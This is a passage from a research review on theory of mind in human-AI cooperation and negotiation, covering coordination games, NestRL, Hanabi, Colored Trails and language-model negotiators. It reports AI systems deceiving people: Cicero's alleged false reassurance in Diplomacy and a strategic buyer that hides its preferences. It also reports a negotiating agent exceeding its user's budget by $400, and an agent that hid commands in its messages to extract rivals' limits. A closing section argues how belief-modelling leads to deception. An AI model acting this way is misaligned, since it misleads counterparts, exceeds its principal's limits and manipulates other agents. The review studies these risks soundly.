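Another limit is that the models of behaviour and belief stay fixed, although people may get better at inferring an AI's goal as they spend more time with it. An AI trained to make its goal obvious to beginners might then take detours that experienced partners don't need. People might also realise that the AI is choosing its movements to influence them and stop taking those movements at face value.

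### Mental models of language-model partners

An AI can understand its partner better without improving the team's results. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an agent on GPT-4o mini for a game in which two cooks prepare burgers. One version had a module that inferred what its partner was trying to do. The module raised the average score from 115.5 to 136 with a scripted partner, but it made no significant difference in a study of 68 people. When neither side could send messages, for example, the average best score was 181 with the module and 177 without it.

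People did feel that the agent with the module understood them better. They judged this mainly by how well its actions fitted theirs, and many found its messages hard to follow while playing. The module inferred the person's intentions, whereas Yu and colleagues' AI plans around what the person infers about the AI, so the result doesn't contradict theirs. But it shows that a gain with simulated partners may disappear with real people.

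People who ask a language-model assistant for help usually know its goal, because they set it. They still have to judge what it needs to know and when to trust its answers. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed results from 667 people who solved problems with and without an AI. GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 percentage points and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 23. People who were better at understanding others' perspectives did better with the AI, but not when they worked alone. This suggests that theory of mind helps people use an assistant, though a correlation can't show that training them in it would improve their results.

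People who know more about how an assistant works can still get worse results with it. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI that suggested sentences, some containing deliberate mistakes. Half watched a video on how to use the AI, and the other half watched one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the AI better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues think this group may have trusted the AI too much. In a pilot with eight people, however, those who saw the longer explanation accepted a smaller share of faulty suggestions, so the effect may not be robust.

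People may need to find out when the AI was wrong for its explanations to help them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier studies of people taking advice from an AI. When people got both explanations and feedback on the outcome, the team tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone, but with explanations and no feedback, it tended to do worse than the better of the two.

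Practice doesn't help everyone equally either. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people English machine translations of spoken French. For each of 16 passages, participants could spend points to have a professional retranslate any sentence, and they scored if a separate program then correctly answered a question about the passage. To do well, they had to spot the mistakes that would change the answer.

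People with fluent or intermediate French scored higher as they went on, which may reflect growing familiarity with the task as well as with the translator. Those with only basic French didn't improve. They tended to request more retranslations to avoid losing points for a wrong answer, so an AI could mistake their lack of French for a low opinion of its translations.

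## Matching levels in cooperative games

Partners who share a goal gain nothing by misleading each other, so they often fail because one misjudges what the other will do. This makes cooperative games useful for testing whether an AI works best with a partner whose reasoning level is exactly one away from its own. The idea has held up well in tests between programs but much less well in tests with people.

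### The two-option game

Mu and colleagues turned the narrow road problem into a repeated game. Two players each choose A or B without talking. Each gets 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. A game lasts 15 rounds, so each player can score at most 75. In the simplest version, players remember only their partner's last choice. Every game starts from a round in which the choices matched, because players who differed at the start would tend to keep differing.

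Suppose both players have just picked B. A level-0 player treats the partner's choice of B as a fixed part of the environment and picks A. A level-1 player expects the partner to switch to A, and so stays on B. A level-2 player expects the partner to stay on B, and so picks A.

| | Partner at level 0 (picks A) | Partner at level 1 (picks B) | Partner at level 2 (picks A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (picks A) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
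| Level 1 (picks B) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Level 2 (picks A) | 0 | 5 | 0 |

When the players reason the same way in the next round, each successful pair stays where it is. The other pairs keep failing, because two level-1 players both stay on B, each expecting the other to switch, and two level-0 players switch together every time.

Mu and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play at each level, with 30 games per pairing. Matched pairs, whose levels differ by one, scored 75 in every game, and mismatched pairs scored 0. The rules of the game guarantee this result for players who reason correctly, so it mainly shows that the model could follow the instructions. When players saw a running count of their partner's choices instead of only the last one, mismatched pairs averaged between 0 and 22 points. Players who keep switching together end up with nearly equal counts of A and B, and the model's choices then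 become random enough that the two players sometimes choose differently by chance.

The researchers also tried three harder tasks. In two of them, the players cross a grid to reach separate targets without blocking each other. On the narrower grid, one player has to step away from its target to let the other past. The third task is based on the cooking video game Overcooked, and the players have to make and deliver onion soup in a shared kitchen. The table shows the average number of steps each kind of pair needed, with failures counted as the maximum number of steps allowed.

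| Task | Step limit | Matched pairs | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider grid | 30 | 5.9–6.1 | 23.4–30 |
| Narrower grid | 30 | 7.1–8.1 | 29.9–30 |
| Overcooked | 100 | 43.8–51.0 | 83.5–100 |

### Estimating the partner's level

An agent that doesn't know its partner's level has to work it out during the game. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent, A-ToM, runs three predictors, one each for a partner at level 0, 1 and 2. Before each move, it chooses one predictor and responds to the partner action that predictor forecasts. Afterwards, it compares all three forecasts with what the partner did.

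The researchers tried two ways of choosing a predictor. Follow-the-Leader always uses the predictor with the fewest mistakes so far. Hedge starts each predictor with a weight of 1 and multiplies that weight by e^(−1), about 0.37, after each mistake. It then picks a predictor at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. If the partner stays on B after a failed round, the level-1 predictor was right and the other two were wrong, so Hedge raises the level-1 predictor's probability from 33% to 58%. A second such round would raise it to 79%.

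A-ToM can't distinguish level 0 from level 2 in this game, but the correct reply to both is the same.

Both versions did almost as well as a matched agent when their partners stayed at a fixed level. Follow-the-Leader scored 75 with partners at levels 0 and 2, and 70 with partners at level 1. It lost one round with level-1 partners because it starts by assuming its partner is at level 0.

Two Follow-the-Leader agents scored 0 with each other. Both start from the same assumption, see the same failure and revise it in the same way, so they keep making the same choice. Two Hedge agents averaged 68 because their random picks eventually differed. Hedge had a similar advantage on the grids, but in Overcooked the two versions did about equally well. An agent that adapts to its partner can therefore fail when the partner adapts in the same way, even if each would have done well with a partner that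 didn't adapt.

### When matching matters less

Mu and colleagues also ran a version with three options, in which players again score by choosing differently, so any choice by the partner now leaves two good replies. They raised the model's temperature as well, which makes its output more varied. Mismatched pairs averaged between 41 and 66 points, and matched pairs between 47 and 74. Random play would average 50, so one matched pairing did slightly worse than chance. The researchers conclude that matching matters most when few replies work and both players choose rationally. They changed the number of options and the temperature together, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

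Everyday cooperation often looks more like the three-option game. If two people are clearing a table, almost any division of the work will do, and neither is likely to follow a fixed rule. Mu and colleagues tested A-ToM only with other programs. In Overcooked, A-ToM took about 48 or 49 steps on average with a range of partners. An older agent that was trained among a population of other agents, and had no model of its partner's reasoning, took about the same number.

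### Complementary levels with people

*Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025) tested the idea with people. In each of 90 trials, a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building. In some trials they rescue the most victims by splitting up, in others by going together, and in the rest one room is better for each of them whatever the other does.

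The researchers built two agents on a model of how people learn from experience, which estimates an option's value from the remembered outcomes of similar choices. The level-1 agent learns which rooms yield rewards and ignores its partner. The level-2 agent contains a copy of the level-1 agent, uses it to predict the partner's room, and then picks the best room given that prediction. In simulations, a level-1 agent paired with a level-2 agent did better than two agents at the same level, most clearly when they needed to split up.

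The advantage disappeared with people. The researchers analysed results from 194 participants, each paired with one kind of AI. They tried to hold people at level 1 by hiding the partner's choices. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), teams averaged 0.64 with the level-2 agent and 0.65 with the level-1 agent. A partner that chose at random scored 0.54 and an optimal one 0.86, so the level-2 agent had plenty of room to do better.

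The most likely explanation is that the agent predicted people badly. Its built-in model matched at most 65% of their choices, even by the end. In the two-option game, an agent with that accuracy would earn 3.25 points a round, compared with 2.5 for tossing a coin and 5 for perfect prediction. After Seow and colleagues fitted the model to each person, it matched 80% of choices by the fifth block of three trials. They then replayed people's recorded choices to a level-2 agent with the fitted model, and the agent did better in trials where the partners needed to split up. But they had fitted the model to the same choices the agent then had to predict, and recorded choices can't change in response to what the agent does.

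Participants also earned their bonus only from trials in which one room was better regardless, so they had little financial reason to care about the other trials. Some may have thought about their partner even though they saw none of its choices. The experiment shows that reasoning one level above a person gains little when the model of that person is poor, but it doesn't refute matching.

The theory-of-mind module that Zhang and colleagues tested in their burger game didn't significantly raise scores with people either. The earlier gain with a scripted partner came from only ten games with each version, and scores varied so much that the gain could be due to chance. The module also updated its model of the partner only once every 75 steps in a 500-step game, which may be too slow when a cook changes task every few seconds.

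### Why no learner can cooperate with everyone

People also adapt to the AI while it adapts to them. Ideally, an AI would learn to cooperate with any partner who is willing to cooperate in some way. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove that no learning method can do this.

Suppose Ella and Walter repeatedly choose one of ten meeting places, scoring 1 if they choose the same place and 0 if they don't. Walter is forgiving, meaning that if Ella settled on one place for good, her long-run average score would be the same whatever she had chosen before. Loftin and Oliehoek show that for any learning method Ella uses, there is some forgiving Walter with whom she scores lower than if she had always gone to the best place.

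The proof considers two kinds of learner:

- Ella eventually settles on one place. Walter chooses at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on he meets her only at the place where she was least likely to settle, and keeps choosing at random if she goes anywhere else.
- Ella never stops experimenting. Walter works out how long she is likely to stick with her current place and chooses at random for that long. He would start meeting her there just afterwards, but she has usually moved on.

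If her method might do either, Walter uses whichever strategy costs her more. With N places, he can keep her average below the best possible by an amount as close as he likes to

½ · ((N − 2) / N)²

which is 0.32 with ten places. The loss approaches one half as the number of places grows.

This Walter is unrealistic because he has to know Ella's learning method in detail, and in the mixed case his strategy may be impossible for any computer program to carry out. It is still unknown whether a program could learn to cooperate with every forgiving partner that is also a program.

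But Loftin and Oliehoek point out that simple learners cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose Walter always goes where Ella has gone most often. If she has chosen the café 1,000 times and then tries the library, he won't follow until she has gone to the library more than 1,000 times. After 500 visits to the library, she would reasonably but wrongly conclude that he will never come.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest that a learner should only have to cooperate with partners whose behaviour makes sense given some belief about the learner. A cognitive hierarchy is one way to define these partners. Level 0 would contain partners who never adapt, level 1 those who adapt to partners who never adapt, and so on. This would rule out a Walter whose behaviour suits no plausible Ella. The idea is promising, but they leave it to future work to find a method guaranteed to cooperate with all the remaining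 partners.

### Training one level at a time

*NestRL* turns this kind of hierarchy into a training method and tests it in a version of Overcooked with three recipes. A barrier divides the kitchen, and every recipe needs one ingredient from each side, so the two cooks have to settle on the same recipe without talking. They have 40 steps to deliver it, and each pair plays five episodes in a row.

The researchers wrote three level-0 cooks by hand, each of which always makes the same recipe. They trained level-1 agents with all three, then trained a level-2 agent with ten level-1 agents. At each stage, they froze the agents from the level below, which could still react during play but no longer learned.

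The level-1 agents learned to wait and follow, committing to a recipe after their partner in 85.5% of episodes. The level-2 agent learned to lead, committing first in 79.6% of episodes with level-1 partners it had not trained with. Agents trained only with the fixed cooks committed first in 23% to 46% of episodes with such partners, so both cooks could end up waiting, like two level-1 players in the two-option game.

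The researchers applied the same training to five other learning methods. The table shows how often each delivered a recipe with unfamiliar level-1 partners.

| Learning method | Trained with fixed partners | Trained with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

Each method's agents played with test partners built with the same method, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But all six methods improved, which is good evidence that the choice of training partners matters more here than the details of the agent's design.

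### Private signals

Agents that learn together tend to invent private signals. For example, two cooks might treat a step to the left as a preference for lettuce, which would mean nothing to anyone else. In *NestRL*, agents trained together delivered in 100% of episodes with their training partners, but in only 18.75% with partners from other training runs. Some pairs failed even though both had learned to make the same recipe. The success rates of agents trained level by level fell by 5 to 28 percentage points with new partners.

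A theorem in the paper states that training by levels prevents such signals under three assumptions:

1. The hand-written level-0 agents use no private signals.
2. Each learner trains with at least two partners, drawn at random, and finds the policy with the highest average score. Some policy must exist that is ideal with every one of those partners.
3. The partners stay frozen while the learner trains.

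If a single policy is ideal with every partner, the learner with the highest average score across partners must also be ideal with each one. The paper defines a private signal as one that works only with a partner who shares it. No level-0 agent shares such a signal, so a level-1 agent that relied on one couldn't be ideal with any level-0 agent. The same argument applies to level 2 and each higher level.

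The theorem depends mostly on the second assumption, which real training only approximates. An agent that succeeds in 82% of episodes is not an ideal partner for everyone. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent that works fairly well with strangers but depends partly on the habits of the partners it trained with.

This kind of dependence appeared in an earlier experiment with Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to tell each other what they hold. The highest possible score is 25. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, started from a level-0 player that moves at random, so its moves carry no hidden meaning. They trained levels 1 to 5 one after another, freezing each level before starting the next. The level-5 agent averaged 22.8 with the level-4 agent it had trained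 with, but 17.0 with level-4 agents from other runs. In about a fifth of the games with these unfamiliar partners, it made so many mistakes that the team lost all its points.

When they trained all five levels at the same time instead, the averages were 23.5 and 23.2. This seems to contradict the case for freezing partners, but freezing only stops two agents from inventing a code together. A learner can still come to rely on a frozen partner's quirks. Each Hanabi learner had a single partner, whereas the NestRL agents had several. A partner that keeps learning also changes its behaviour during training, which in effect gives the learner several partners. The Hanabi and NestRL results agree if meeting a variety of partners protects an agent, whether or not those partners are frozen.

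Hanabi also shows that matched levels aren't always necessary. In the simultaneous version, two level-5 agents averaged 22.3, almost as much as a level-5 agent paired with a level-4 one. Two level-2 agents averaged 15.0, compared with 10.0 for a level-2 agent paired with a level-1 one. Each added level reverses the agent's choice on the narrow road, but in Hanabi the best reply to a sensible way of giving hints is probably to give hints in much the same way, so the higher levels become more alike.

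Cui and colleagues also tested their agents with a bot trained on 208,974 recorded games to imitate human moves. Agents trained one level after another scored an average of 13.0 with the bot, and those trained at the same time averaged 15.9. An agent trained to respond to all the levels at once, with more weight on the top two, averaged 16.6. Agents trained on a Poisson mixture of lower levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy model, averaged 14.6, perhaps because most of their training partners were weak players who gave unreliable hints. The bot is a limited stand-in for people because it only copies their moves, and no live players took part in the test.

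### NestRL with people and with a language model

The strongest evidence for training by levels comes from a study in which 25 people each played ten episodes with NestRL and ten with PACE, which the researchers considered the best of the other methods. Teams delivered the recipe in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE, a statistically significant difference. NestRL's delivery rate rose over each run of five episodes, while PACE's stayed flat. People also felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it more adaptive (4.4 out of 7, compared with 2.6 for PACE).

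With 25 participants, the true gap could be much smaller or larger than the one measured. The study also compared against a PACE agent trained only with fixed partners. When PACE was trained with adaptive partners, it did as well as NestRL's own method, so the study supports training with adaptive partners rather than NestRL's particular agent.

In a harder version of the kitchen, each partner can make only two of six recipes, and the agent has to find out which. NestRL delivered in 77% of episodes and the other methods in 28% to 41%, although they had trained only with fixed partners. The researchers describe how NestRL picks up an ingredient as a test, watches the partner's reaction and changes recipe if necessary. This testing may explain only a small part of its success. Its first pickup already suited the partner in 87% of episodes, perhaps because it remembered earlier episodes with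 the same partner. When the pickup didn't suit the partner, NestRL switched 61% of the time, and only 21% of those episodes succeeded.

GPT-6.1 also played with these partners, using a program that prompts it to predict its partner's intention before planning its own moves. Without any training with them, it delivered in 89% of episodes in the three-recipe kitchen, where it could pick any recipe and let the partner follow. In the six-recipe kitchen it delivered in only 33%, though its success rate rose from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth. A capable model may therefore not need special training to lead a willing partner, but GPT-6.1 was slow to learn what a less flexible partner could do.

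### Explicit recursion or adaptive training partners

NestRL's levels exist only during training. When the agent plays, it relies on its learned summary of the interaction and, unlike an I-POMDP, doesn't calculate what its partner believes about it. The method called Generalist has no separate part for representing its partner, yet it improved from 53% to 87%. An agent can evidently learn to influence an adaptive partner without explicit nested beliefs.

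It is less clear whether training needs the levels themselves. In NestRL, the levels make the partners adaptive, so a comparison with agents trained on fixed partners can't separate the effect of the levels from the effect of adaptation. A better test would train one agent with level-1 partners and another with partners that adapt for some other reason, such as models fitted to records of people learning to work together. If both agents did equally well with new people, the levels would be just a convenient way to produce adaptive partners.

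Evidence from studies with people so far supports training agents with adaptive partners. NestRL and the belief-aware AI of Yu and colleagues both trained with partners that responded to them, and both did better with people than agents trained with fixed partners. In the studies by Seow and by Zhang, adding an explicit model of the partner did not significantly change team scores, but neither study tested an agent like A-ToM, which estimates its partner's level of reasoning as it plays. Such an agent is most likely to help when few responses work and the partner is fairly predictable, as when two people meet in a narrow corridor.

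Future tests also need to give people time to adapt. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played a single 200-step Overcooked episode with each of six agents, which left little time for either side to adjust. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games of 2,400 steps, partly so the researchers could see teams adapt within a game.

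Scores alone can also fail to reveal the adaptation. In an Overcooked study described in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people gradually took over more of the deliveries from their AI partner, while team performance stayed the same. The score would not have revealed that an agent still expecting the original division of work was increasingly wrong about its human partners.

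## Evidence from negotiation

An agent that makes its goal obvious helps both itself and its partner in a cooperative game, but doing so in a negotiation can cost it money. Both sides want a deal that leaves them better off, but each wants a larger share of the gain. Each offer reveals something about what the sender wants, and both sides know this. The sender may therefore choose an offer for the impression it makes, and the receiver has to decide whether to trust that impression.

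Negotiators can therefore do well in two ways. Individual gain is how much better off one side is with a deal than without one, and joint gain is the total for both sides.

### An offer chosen for what it suggests

Suppose Walter is letting a flat to Ella. They have agreed on the rent, but not on whether she moves in on the 1st or the 15th. Walter would gain £200 from the earlier date, because the flat would otherwise stand empty. Half of all tenants would gain £100 by moving in early, and the other half would lose £100 because they would be paying for two homes. Walter doesn't know which group Ella is in. She asks for a date, and he then makes one final offer. If she refuses it, she moves in on the 15th at the agreed rent.

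| Ella prefers | Ella asks for | Walter's offer for the 1st | Ella's gain | Walter's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1st | The 1st | She pays £90 extra | £10 | £290 | £300 |
| The 1st | The 15th, and he believes her | She gets £110 off | £210 | £90 | £300 |
| The 15th | The 15th, and he believes her | She gets £110 off | £10 | £90 | £100 |
| The 15th | The 15th, and he ignores it | She pays £90 extra, so she refuses | £0 | £0 | £0 |

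If Ella prefers the 1st, she does best by asking for the 15th and then agreeing to the 1st in return for a concession from Walter. Walter uses first-order theory of mind when he infers her preference from her request, and Ella uses second-order theory of mind when she chooses her request based on what he will infer from it.

Her bluff only moves money from Walter to her, but it does more damage once he expects it. If both kinds of tenant ask for the 15th, he learns nothing from the request. Offering the discount earns him £90 for certain, while asking for an extra £90 earns him £290 half the time, or £145 on average, so he asks for the extra £90. Tenants who bluff now gain only £10, no more than if they had been honest. Tenants who really prefer the 15th refuse, so they and Walter lose a joint gain of £100. Walter is also worse off, averaging £145 instead of the £190 he would average if every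 tenant were honest.

### What theory of mind adds in Colored Trails

Colored Trails is a board game that Barbara Grosz, Sarit Kraus and colleagues designed to study such decisions. In the version that de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) used in *Negotiating with other minds*, two players start in the middle of a 5-by-5 board of coloured tiles. Each has four coloured chips and a secret goal three or four steps away. Players use up a chip of the same colour to move onto a tile. A player earns 100 points for each step towards the goal, another 500 for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip. The players take turns proposing an exchange of chips until one accepts or withdraws, and both lose a point each round.

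Zero-order agents learn which offers partners tend to accept. First-order agents also infer the partner's goal from its offers, and second-order agents consider what their own offers suggest about their goal. In one example, one offer rules out five of the agent's 12 possible goals, which helps its partner find a trade that suits both, while another rules out only two and leaves the partner less sure of the goal. The second-order agent makes the offer it expects will earn it more.

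The results also depended on how strongly each agent adjusted its expectations after an offer or a rejection.

| Pair | Individual gains | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two zero-order agents | The more stubborn agent gets more | Over 400 points at best, but no deal if neither adjusts |
| Zero-order and first-order | The zero-order agent gets more | No higher than for two zero-order agents |
| First-order and second-order | The second-order agent gets more | Depends mostly on how quickly the first-order agent adjusts |
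| Two second-order agents | Roughly equal | Below the zero-order best, but each agent's best setting is also best for the pair |

First-order reasoning mostly prevented breakdowns, but to the reasoner's own disadvantage, because a first-order agent makes the concession itself when it sees that a stubborn partner won't move. A first-order agent can also be too pessimistic. When it had to go first and was slow to adjust, it assumed that its partner would be just as slow and withdrew without making an offer. Second-order agents had a clear individual advantage over first-order partners but none over zero-order ones, which don't try to interpret offers.

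De Weerd and colleagues expected joint gains to rise with the order of reasoning, but found no evidence of a direct effect. Second-order reasoning instead helped by making cooperation more stable. Zero-order agents can do very well together, but each has an incentive to become more stubborn, until they stop reaching deals. Second-order agents don't have this incentive.

In a later version, two rivals each make one offer to a third player, who takes the better one. All three players can see each other's goals. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) found in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* that each of the first three orders of reasoning helped the agent using it, but a fourth added nothing. The third player's gain and the joint gain stopped growing after the second order.

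When both rivals moved from zero-order to second-order reasoning on a fixed board, the three players' joint gain rose from about 51 to 57 points, but the third player received all of the increase. Its gain rose from 21.4 to 28.1 points, while each rival's fell slightly, from 15.0 to 14.4. Each rival had to make a more generous offer because it expected the other to do the same.

First-order reasoning was worth only 2 points against a zero-order rival when the board and goals never changed, but 22 points when every game had a new board. The 22-point figure partly reflects a weak baseline, because the zero-order agents in this study learned about each board separately and asked for all the chips on a new one. The zero-order agents in the 2015 study learned from the number of chips changing hands, so they could make sensible offers on boards they had never seen.

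### People against Colored Trails agents

In the 2015 study, 27 students also played 24 games each, eight against each order of agent. They scored 60 points more than the zero-order agents, 50 fewer than the first-order agents and about the same as the second-order agents. Games against second-order agents also tended to come closest to outcomes where neither side could gain without the other losing.

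The students didn't know that the agents differed, but their offers looked more like second-order reasoning when they faced a second-order agent. This is encouraging for using such agents to train negotiators. However, a third-order agent made this assessment, and it could only compare the offers with its own models of lower orders, so the students may have reached similar offers in some other way. The researchers also chose games in which simulated agents of different orders got different results, which may exaggerate how much the order matters in ordinary bargaining.

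An agent can also learn a model of people from their past choices. In a related game, players could reveal their goals before bargaining. An overview, *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), reports that SIGAL, an agent that combined decision theory with machine learning, significantly outperformed people in both roles. An agent that played an equilibrium strategy did not significantly outperform them in either role. As in the rescue game that Seow and colleagues tested, an agent seems to need a model that fits the people it meets, whatever its depth of reasoning.

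### A buyer who hides what it likes

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler model to study what happens as both sides reason more deeply. A simulated buyer first takes an apple or an orange for free, but has to walk to it. The seller watches and then sets prices for a second apple and a second orange, and the buyer has to buy one of them. The values of an apple and an orange to the buyer add up to 10. The two distances also add up to 10, as do the two prices. The buyer's total is the value of the fruit it took plus the value of the fruit it bought, minus the distance walked and the price paid. The seller's total is the price paid.

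Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. A naive buyer treats the first choice as a separate decision and walks to the orange. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to this buyer and charges about that much. If the buyer takes the apple instead, the seller can infer only that the apple is worth at least 1, so the seller's best prices are 5.25 for the apple and 4.75 for the orange. These figures leave out the random errors that the published model allows for.

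| | Buyer takes the orange first | Buyer takes the apple first |
|---|---|---|
| First fruit, minus the walk | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Price of the second orange | 9 | 4.75 |
| Buyer's total | 1 | 4.25 |
| Seller's total | 9 | 4.75 |
| Joint total | 10 | 9 |

The buyer gains 3.25 points by pretending to like apples, and the seller loses 4.25. The one-point difference is what the buyer wastes on a fruit it doesn't want.

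A seller that reasons more deeply knows that any buyer who plans ahead will take the nearby apple, so it ignores the choice and charges 5 for each fruit. At these distances, a naive buyer's choice carries about 0.47 bits of information about its preferences. A strategic buyer's choice carries none, so even a sceptical seller can't learn the buyer's preferences from it. Averaged over all possible preferences, the seller earns 5.41 from naive buyers, 4.99 if a strategic buyer fools it, and 5.00 if it is sceptical.

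The seller therefore loses the most, and becoming sceptical barely helps. Honest buyers can lose too. Alon and colleagues found that a sceptical seller treats a walk to the more distant fruit as very strong evidence that the buyer likes it, and raises the price. A buyer that reasons more deeply still and anticipates this scepticism gains little, managing only small deceptions, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away.

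Scepticism does more harm when there is no trick to detect. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024) reports that overly cautious simulated agents wrongly concluded that a sincere partner was trying to trick them, and did worse as a result. Alon (2026), in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, adds that deep reasoners can read intentions into random behaviour.

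### Cicero and the question of honesty

In November 2022, Meta's AI researchers presented Cicero, a program that negotiated with people in ordinary language. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make non-binding deals in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously.

Cicero used the board and its conversations to predict what each player would do. It then refined these predictions and its own plan together, looking for moves that served each player's interests and stayed close to how people usually play. A language model wrote messages consistent with the moves Cicero planned to make and those it sought from its partner. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Because Diplomacy players compete for a fixed total, these results show a large individual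 gain but don't measure joint gains.

Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest. Its messages were supposed to match its plans at the time, though those plans could change. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in 2023. They pointed to a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England and then promised England its support. A change of plan can explain many broken promises, but it is a poor explanation for Cicero reassuring England after agreeing to the attack.

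The two sides also meant different things by honesty. Alon and colleagues say that Cicero's designers barred it from lying, and also that it could learn to hide information. A negotiator can hide information without lying. The buyer who takes the apple, for example, never says anything false.

### What helps language-model negotiators

The largest recent experiment is a competition that MIT researchers ran in 2025, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). They had 253 people write prompts for negotiating agents, which all used GPT-4o-mini. The agents bargained with each other over the sale of a chair, a tenancy and a job, in about 120,000 negotiations. Another model rated each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest).

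In the tenancy and job negotiations, where the sides could trade concessions on different issues, warmer agents earned more for themselves and created more joint value because they reached more deals. When they reached a deal, they earned less from it, and warmth had no significant effect on its joint value. For example, an agent that earns 50 points per deal and reaches a deal in 80% of its negotiations averages 40 points per negotiation, while an agent that earns 60 points per deal but reaches a deal only 60% of the time averages 36. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they made, but created less joint value.

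*The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an MIT article by Walsh, covers a later version of the study with more than 180,000 negotiations. It reports that aggressive agents were also more likely to reach a deadlock. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in the article that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it can't realistically walk away.

The overall winner's prompt told the agent to prepare in detail before bargaining, which included assessing the other side's priorities and what each side knew. The agent reached a deal in 81% of negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and the 93rd for its own share. Modelling the counterpart may have helped, but the prompt also had the agent analyse its own goals, set price limits and compare strategies, and Vaccaro and colleagues didn't test these parts separately.

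The agent that claimed the most value for itself got its information more directly, by hiding commands in its messages that made other agents reveal what they were willing to offer. This suggests that knowing the other side's position helps a negotiator a lot, but not that inferring it from offers works equally well. The method wouldn't work on a person, and the targeted agents rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

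The evidence for style is also indirect, because warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways. It may apply to people, since human and AI ratings of the same kinds of negotiation experience were moderately correlated (0.54). At the time of the write-up, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations with the agents, too few for a reliable ranking.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues' test of K-level prompting comes closer to isolating the effect of modelling the opponent. The method won far more negotiations than a plain prompt, but only slightly more than a prompt to reason step by step. Most of the improvement could therefore come from thinking before making an offer, even without a separate prediction of the opponent. Win rates also measure only individual success, not whether the two sides found better deals.

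*Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models, and Bayesian agents built for the task. The Bayesian agents gained the most from trade, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. People and language models gained about the same overall but used different strategies. The three kinds of player differed in far more than how they modelled each other, so the comparison can't show whether modelling a counterpart improves results. A direct test would give otherwise identical agents the same tone and the same time to think, and let only some of them model the counterpart.

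How much someone gains by delegating a negotiation also depends on whose agent is more capable and whether their own agent follows instructions. Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* describes research in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have if both agents had been equally capable. In one case, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount but agreed to pay $900, which was $400 over the buyer's budget.

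## When influence becomes manipulation

A robot that makes its goal obvious to a partner plans in the same way as a buyer that hides its tastes from a seller. Each predicts how its actions will change the other party's beliefs, then chooses the action with the best outcome for itself. The same ability can therefore help a machine coordinate with people or mislead them.

### From predicting beliefs to changing them

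The argument that modelling people can lead to deception has four premises:

1. An agent that models a person's beliefs can predict how its actions will change them.
2. An agent that maximises its own payoff will use these predictions when it chooses what to do.
3. If its goals differ from the person's, its best plan may involve giving the person a false belief.
4. A person who reasons less deeply than the agent can't work out why it acts as it does.

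The first premise holds only as far as the model is accurate. Yu and colleagues' belief model, for example, matched only 58% of people's guesses about an AI's goal.

For the second premise, Alon and colleagues derive a formula in *ℵ-IPOMDP* for how an agent's action affects its later payoff through the other's beliefs. In simplified form, the effect is

(change in the other's belief) × (resulting change in the other's behaviour) × (resulting change in the agent's payoff)

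Sadigh's driving planner used a similar formula, but it predicted the driver's response directly from the car's movement, without modeling the driver's beliefs. Neither formula has a term for whether the other agent's beliefs are true. An agent that follows either formula avoids causing false beliefs only if they would reduce its payoff, so a designer who wants the agent to be honest has to add that requirement separately.

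The same planning often benefits both sides. Suppose Ella and Walter try to meet every day. Each gets 1 point if they both go to the café, 2 if they both go to the library and nothing if they miss each other. Walter goes wherever Ella went the day before, which so far has been the café. If she keeps going there, each gets 10 points over ten days. If she switches to the library, they miss each other on the first day, but Walter then expects her at the library and goes there from the second day on, so each gets 18.

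Under the third premise, the best plan may, but need not, involve a false belief. People with different goals can gain by being open, as when two negotiators reveal which issues matter most to them and trade concessions. Deception also requires a false belief that the target would find plausible and that would lead the target to act in the deceiver's favour.

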